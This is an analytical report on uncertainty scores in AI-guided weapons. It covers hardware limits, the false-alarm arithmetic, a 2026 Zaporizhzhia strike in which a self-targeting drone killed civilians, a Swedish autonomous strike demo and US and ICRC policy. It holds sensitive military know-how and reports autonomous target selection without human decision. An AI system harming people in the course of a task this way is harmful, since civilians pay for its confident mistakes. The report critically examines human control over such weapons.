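They trained a version of LeNet-5 on the digits 0 to 8 and kept 9 as the unknown class. With the prototype's physical encoding, accuracy on known digits was 99.37%, and average mutual information was almost 26 times as high for the nines as for the known digits. But the chip has only a 4 × 4 grid of cells, and it handled just the layers that average neighbouring values. The setup also needed optical amplifiers, a waveform generator and an oscilloscope, none of which would fit in a seeker. *Uncertainty Reasoning with Photonic Bayesian Machines* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Borras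 and colleagues, 2025) describes a later machine that was tested on images of blood cells and takes 37.5 trillionths of a second per convolution.

Such speeds don't yet carry over to larger networks. *Constrained Co-Design for Photonic Bayesian Neural Networks* (Borras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a ResNet-18 with the later machine's measured limits. When the intermediate results were random, as they are in the real machine, training failed until the researchers widened the range of values the hardware could represent. In a related test, that range had to extend into the thousands, but the real machine's runs only from −1 to 1. The study didn't measure latency or energy. Photonic hardware is the furthest of these designs from use in a weapon.

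### Heat during a flight

None of these studies measured how latency changes as the computer heats up during a flight. In the earlier budget, two ensemble members take 24 ms. If heat slowed the chip to two-thirds of its normal speed, they would take 36 ms and miss the 33 ms deadline.

In analogue hardware, heat can change the results as well as the speed. Klein found that training a network with artificial noise was the best way to make it tolerate an analogue chip's imperfections, but only if the noise in training matched the noise in use. Temperature drift breaks that match, though varying the noise level during training made performance more stable. If a chip uses physical noise to generate disagreement, drift could also alter the uncertainty figure, so a threshold set on a cool test bench might be wrong by the end of a flight.

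## What is a warning worth in flight?

When an uncertainty score is high, a weapon's software can withhold the attack, ask an operator, or keep observing the object for a better picture. The available options depend mostly on whether the radio link works and how much time is left.

### Withhold, ask or look again

| Response | Radio link works | No radio link | Last seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the attack | Possible | Possible | Only if the weapon can still turn away or disarm |
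| Ask an operator | Possible if there is time for a reply | Impossible | Rarely possible |
| Keep observing | Possible while fuel or battery lasts | Possible while fuel or battery lasts | Adds only near-identical frames |

Withholding a strike is simple for a drone that drops bombs and flies home. A missile or one-way attack drone does not return, and it still carries its warhead after the software rejects a target. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand whether it will circle, head for empty ground or disarm itself.

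Asking takes time. Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to receive a picture, look at it and answer. A drone flying at 20 metres a second, as in Scaleout's example, covers 200 metres in that time, and a missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 2.5 kilometres. In a picture 1,000 pixels wide that spans about 53 degrees, a vehicle six metres long is 30 pixels across at 200 metres but only 2.4 at 2.5 kilometres. (A missile's seeker would normally have a narrower view, which gives more pixels at long range.)

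The image is therefore poorest when there is the most time to ask about it. A distant vehicle may get a high uncertainty score just because it is small and blurred, and flying closer will usually fix that. But the details that show it is an ambulance, or a type the network has never seen, may become visible only when it is too late to get a reply.

If the weapon has no link, or the link works but nobody answers, the software has to follow a rule that people chose before launch. If the rule is to attack after a delay, the warning only postpones the attack. If the rule is to hold off, an opponent can stop the weapon by jamming the radio. An opponent might also trigger warnings by making real targets look odd. A military that expects either tactic has a reason to let its weapons attack despite a warning.

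### Why most warnings are false alarms

Suppose a detector labels 1,000 objects as targets over many flights, and 20 of them are unfamiliar. The uncertainty score flags 90% of the unfamiliar objects and 5% of the familiar ones. That gives 18 true alarms (0.9 × 20) and 49 false ones (0.05 × 980), and two unfamiliar objects pass without a warning. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are true, because familiar objects are so much more common.

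Those detection rates are generous, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.98 if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar objects follow bell curves of equal width. Flynn and colleagues' best ensemble reached 0.952 on unknown radar targets. On the same assumption, it would catch about 15 of the 20 unfamiliar objects at the same false-alarm rate. In Ye and colleagues' tests, mutual information caught 66% to 86% of manipulated radar images and wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered ones. At those rates, the 1,000 encounters would produce 98 false alarms and 13 to 17 true ones, so at most 15% of the alarms would be true.

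The next table shows what happens if the user raises the threshold until only 1% of familiar objects set off an alarm, and what happens if unfamiliar objects become ten times as common. The figures for the higher threshold again assume bell curves.

| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18 | 49 | 2 | 27% |
| Higher threshold | 15 | 10 | 5 | 60% |
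| Original threshold, 200 unfamiliar objects | 180 | 40 | 20 | 82% |

Users will feel pressure to raise the threshold. At 30 seconds each, checking the 49 false alarms takes about 25 minutes, and each check may lose a target. People who find nothing wrong in three out of four warnings are likely to stop checking them carefully. Missed warnings are much less visible, because a one-way drone destroys its own computer on impact and the crew may never learn what it hit.

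A warning that is usually false can still be worth obeying. In the original example, withholding every flagged attack gives up 49 attacks on familiar objects to avoid 18 on unfamiliar ones. This is worthwhile if attacking an unfamiliar object is more than about 2.7 times as bad as forgoing an attack on a familiar one. Most people would put the ratio far higher if the unfamiliar object could be an ambulance or a school bus.

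The bottom row of the table is a reason not to treat 27% as a fixed property of the detector. The share of unfamiliar objects can jump when a unit moves to a new area or an opponent brings in new vehicles. An operator who had learned to ignore the warnings in the old area would then be ignoring mostly true ones. (The 5% false-alarm rate may not hold there either, since new weather or terrain can raise the score of familiar vehicles.)

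### Why ten frames are worth little more than one

A camera that delivers 30 frames a second makes it tempting to wait for several warnings before believing one, or to treat ten confident frames in a row as strong evidence. But consecutive frames show the same object from nearly the same angle, in the same light, to the same network, so they mostly share their errors. The formula for correlated ensemble members applies here too. If the errors of any two frames have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ frames are worth

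$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten frames with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 10/9.1, or about 1.1, and even an endless supply would be worth only 1.11.

Software that ignores the correlation between frames can become far too confident. Suppose tank and truck are equally likely beforehand, and each frame favours "tank" by 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. Multiplying the odds over ten frames as if they were independent gives about a million to one. Counting the ten frames as 1.1 independent frames gives roughly 4.6 to 1, a probability of 0.82.

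Averaging over frames reduces errors that change from one frame to the next. Scaleout's drone averages a target's estimated position over successive detections, giving more weight to confident ones. Single-frame estimates had errors of 0.5% to 5%, and the average came within one to two metres of the true position. Much of the single-frame error comes from the edges of the detector's bounding box shifting between frames, and averaging largely cancels these shifts.

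A wrong label is usually more persistent. A decoy that looks like a radar vehicle in one frame will probably look like one in the next hundred. Scaleout's software ranks targets with a formula, and the company mentions the number of sightings as one way detections differ. If the formula rewards repeated sightings, a persistent mistake could move up the list.

Views from different directions are worth more. At a correlation of 0.5, ten of them are worth 1.8 independent frames, and at 0.2 they are worth 3.6. Getting them means flying around the object, which takes time and may expose the drone. In the last second of an approach, the camera captures 30 more frames, but the angle barely changes.

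### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone without a radio killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was flying towards a petrol station in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The investigators found cameras in the wreckage but no antennas.

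They believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place like the petrol station, and that the onboard software then picks the exact target, such as propane tanks. They base this partly on the targeting code on the drone's computer module.

The drone never reached its target. According to DroneXL, it failed to get around an apartment building, crashed into a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) also reports that it hit a wall first and scattered shrapnel. The collision points to a failure of navigation or steering. Neither report shows a recognition error, since the software may have identified a target correctly, wrongly or not at all before the crash.

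A better uncertainty estimate for the label "propane tank" would therefore probably not have saved these three people. It might not have helped if the drone had flown on, either, because the station's propane tanks were what the developers had trained it to find, and the label would have been right. The score concerns only what an object is, not whether people are standing next to it or whether the law permits attacking it.

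The drone had no radio, so its software also could not refer the decision to a person. It could at most have held off or kept looking, and a drone that holds off over a city still has a live warhead and a limited battery.

Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, cited by DroneXL, says the developers used simulations to teach the drone which objects to look for. If he is right, every real flight involves a distribution shift from the training data, and this kind of shift badly hurt the performance of Flynn and colleagues' radar networks. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, thinks the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so that they can correct them.

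The evidence comes from one side of the war. Reporters photographed computer modules in two other drones, but Meduza notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians. According to DroneXL, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, considers the civilians' deaths the first documented deaths from a Russian self-targeting drone.

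### The Swedish demonstration and the figure of 89%

In January 2026 a small drone running Scaleout's software flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. People defined the mission, set its limits and pressed the button that started it, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026). A pilot stood by but did not step in. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map that people had drawn.

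The radio link stayed up throughout, so the operators could have answered a question or called off the attack. The demonstration shows that the software could find, rank and strike a vehicle without help, but not how it would behave once nobody could intervene. It also gives almost no information about warnings, because one successful strike cannot show how often the software would refrain from striking a wrong target.

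Scaleout's account of tests at Karlskoga in Sweden may describe a different trial. Scaleout names the Airolit S1 as the drone, whereas InternetUA names BAE Systems' ALMA. Scaleout lists missile-launcher, command and radar vehicles as the targets. It also reports that heavy fog challenged the detection models, but gives no figures for the models' accuracy or confidence in those conditions.

Pixel Magazine's article on the company, *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026), describes a quadcopter approaching a target while a screen shows the abbreviation for a military vehicle and an identification probability of 89%. This figure is the confidence for one vehicle at one moment, not the share of vehicles that the system identified correctly in a test. The magazine does not date the scene to January, and Scaleout's account does not contain the figure.

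Even if the detector is well calibrated for conditions on that range, about 11 of every 100 labels with this figure are wrong. A viewer can't tell from the screen whether anyone has checked the detector's calibration on snow. The figure also doesn't show what else the object might be, whether a separately trained network would give the same label, or how much confidence the detector would assign to a tractor that wasn't in its training data.

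The magazine reports that the drone then fires automatically. If so, no one judges at that moment whether 89% is enough. Someone presumably chose a threshold earlier, without seeing this vehicle or its surroundings.

### What US policy requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) includes a rule for weapons that cannot stay within their limits. The directive covers both autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

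A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. Without a radio link, it can only end the engagement.

To follow that rule, the weapon must be able to detect that it has left its limits. A clock and a navigation system can do this for time and area, at least when navigation works. Detecting that the weather, terrain or vehicles differ from those in testing is much harder, and an onboard uncertainty score could help. But the directive sets no minimum detection rate for such a score.

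According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, American rules require new testing when the way a system operates changes, including through machine learning. Scaleout, which is not subject to those rules, describes sending updated networks to whole swarms without manual work. Each retrained network would need its uncertainty threshold checked again as well as its accuracy, which is hard to do when updates are frequent and automatic.

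Just Security points out that some weapons can run fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because policy requires their users to operate them that way. A change of policy could therefore remove the operator without any change to the detector or its warnings.

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the American directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September, and a review every year after that. The requirements described here are from the 2023 version and may change. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid revision if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force.

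Shorter testing would be a particular problem for uncertainty scores, because only tests can establish their detection and false-alarm rates. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already called the 2023 rules an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

### Does a warning support human control or replace it?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has urged governments since 2021 to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to ban those that target people, and to limit the types of target, area, duration and situations of use for the rest, with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (El País, 2026) reports that the ICRC vehemently opposes AI weapons without human involvement, while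 some experts consider such weapons safer.

An uncertainty score only partly meets the demand for predictability. The person who launches a weapon needs to know beforehand what it is likely to do, but the score for a particular object does not exist until the camera sees that object. Even if tests showed that the software holds off from attacking 90% of unfamiliar objects, the user would not know which objects make up the other 10%, or whether any are in the area.

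There is a good argument that onboard uncertainty estimates support human control. In the earlier example, an operator who could not examine all 1,000 objects could examine the 67 flagged ones and find 18 of the 20 unfamiliar ones. If jamming cuts the link, a weapon programmed to hold off when uncertain still follows a limit that people chose. Recorded uncertainty scores could also help investigators reconstruct an attack and show developers which training images are missing.

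Critics can answer that the same figures make it easier to justify removing the operator. Of the 933 objects without an alarm, only two (0.2%) are unfamiliar. A supplier could present that as evidence that nobody needs to look at objects that set off no alarm.

That 0.2% is much less reassuring than it looks, because the 90% detection rate is an average over different kinds of unfamiliar object. If a common farm vehicle produces the same internal features as a missile launcher, the detector may miss it every time. If all 20 unfamiliar objects were farm vehicles of that type, the detector might flag only one, the same 5% rate as for familiar objects. The 0.2% also leaves out familiar objects with wrong labels and correctly labelled targets with civilians beside them. An operator watching the video might notice people sheltering by a wall, which a score for the vehicle's class would not reflect.

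The case for adding a warning to a supervised weapon is therefore stronger than the case for replacing the supervision with the warning. If an operator still makes the decision when the uncertainty score is low, they may catch a mistake that the score missed. But if a low score is enough to authorise the attack, as seems to happen in the scene with the 89% figure, the weapon acts on every confident mistake.
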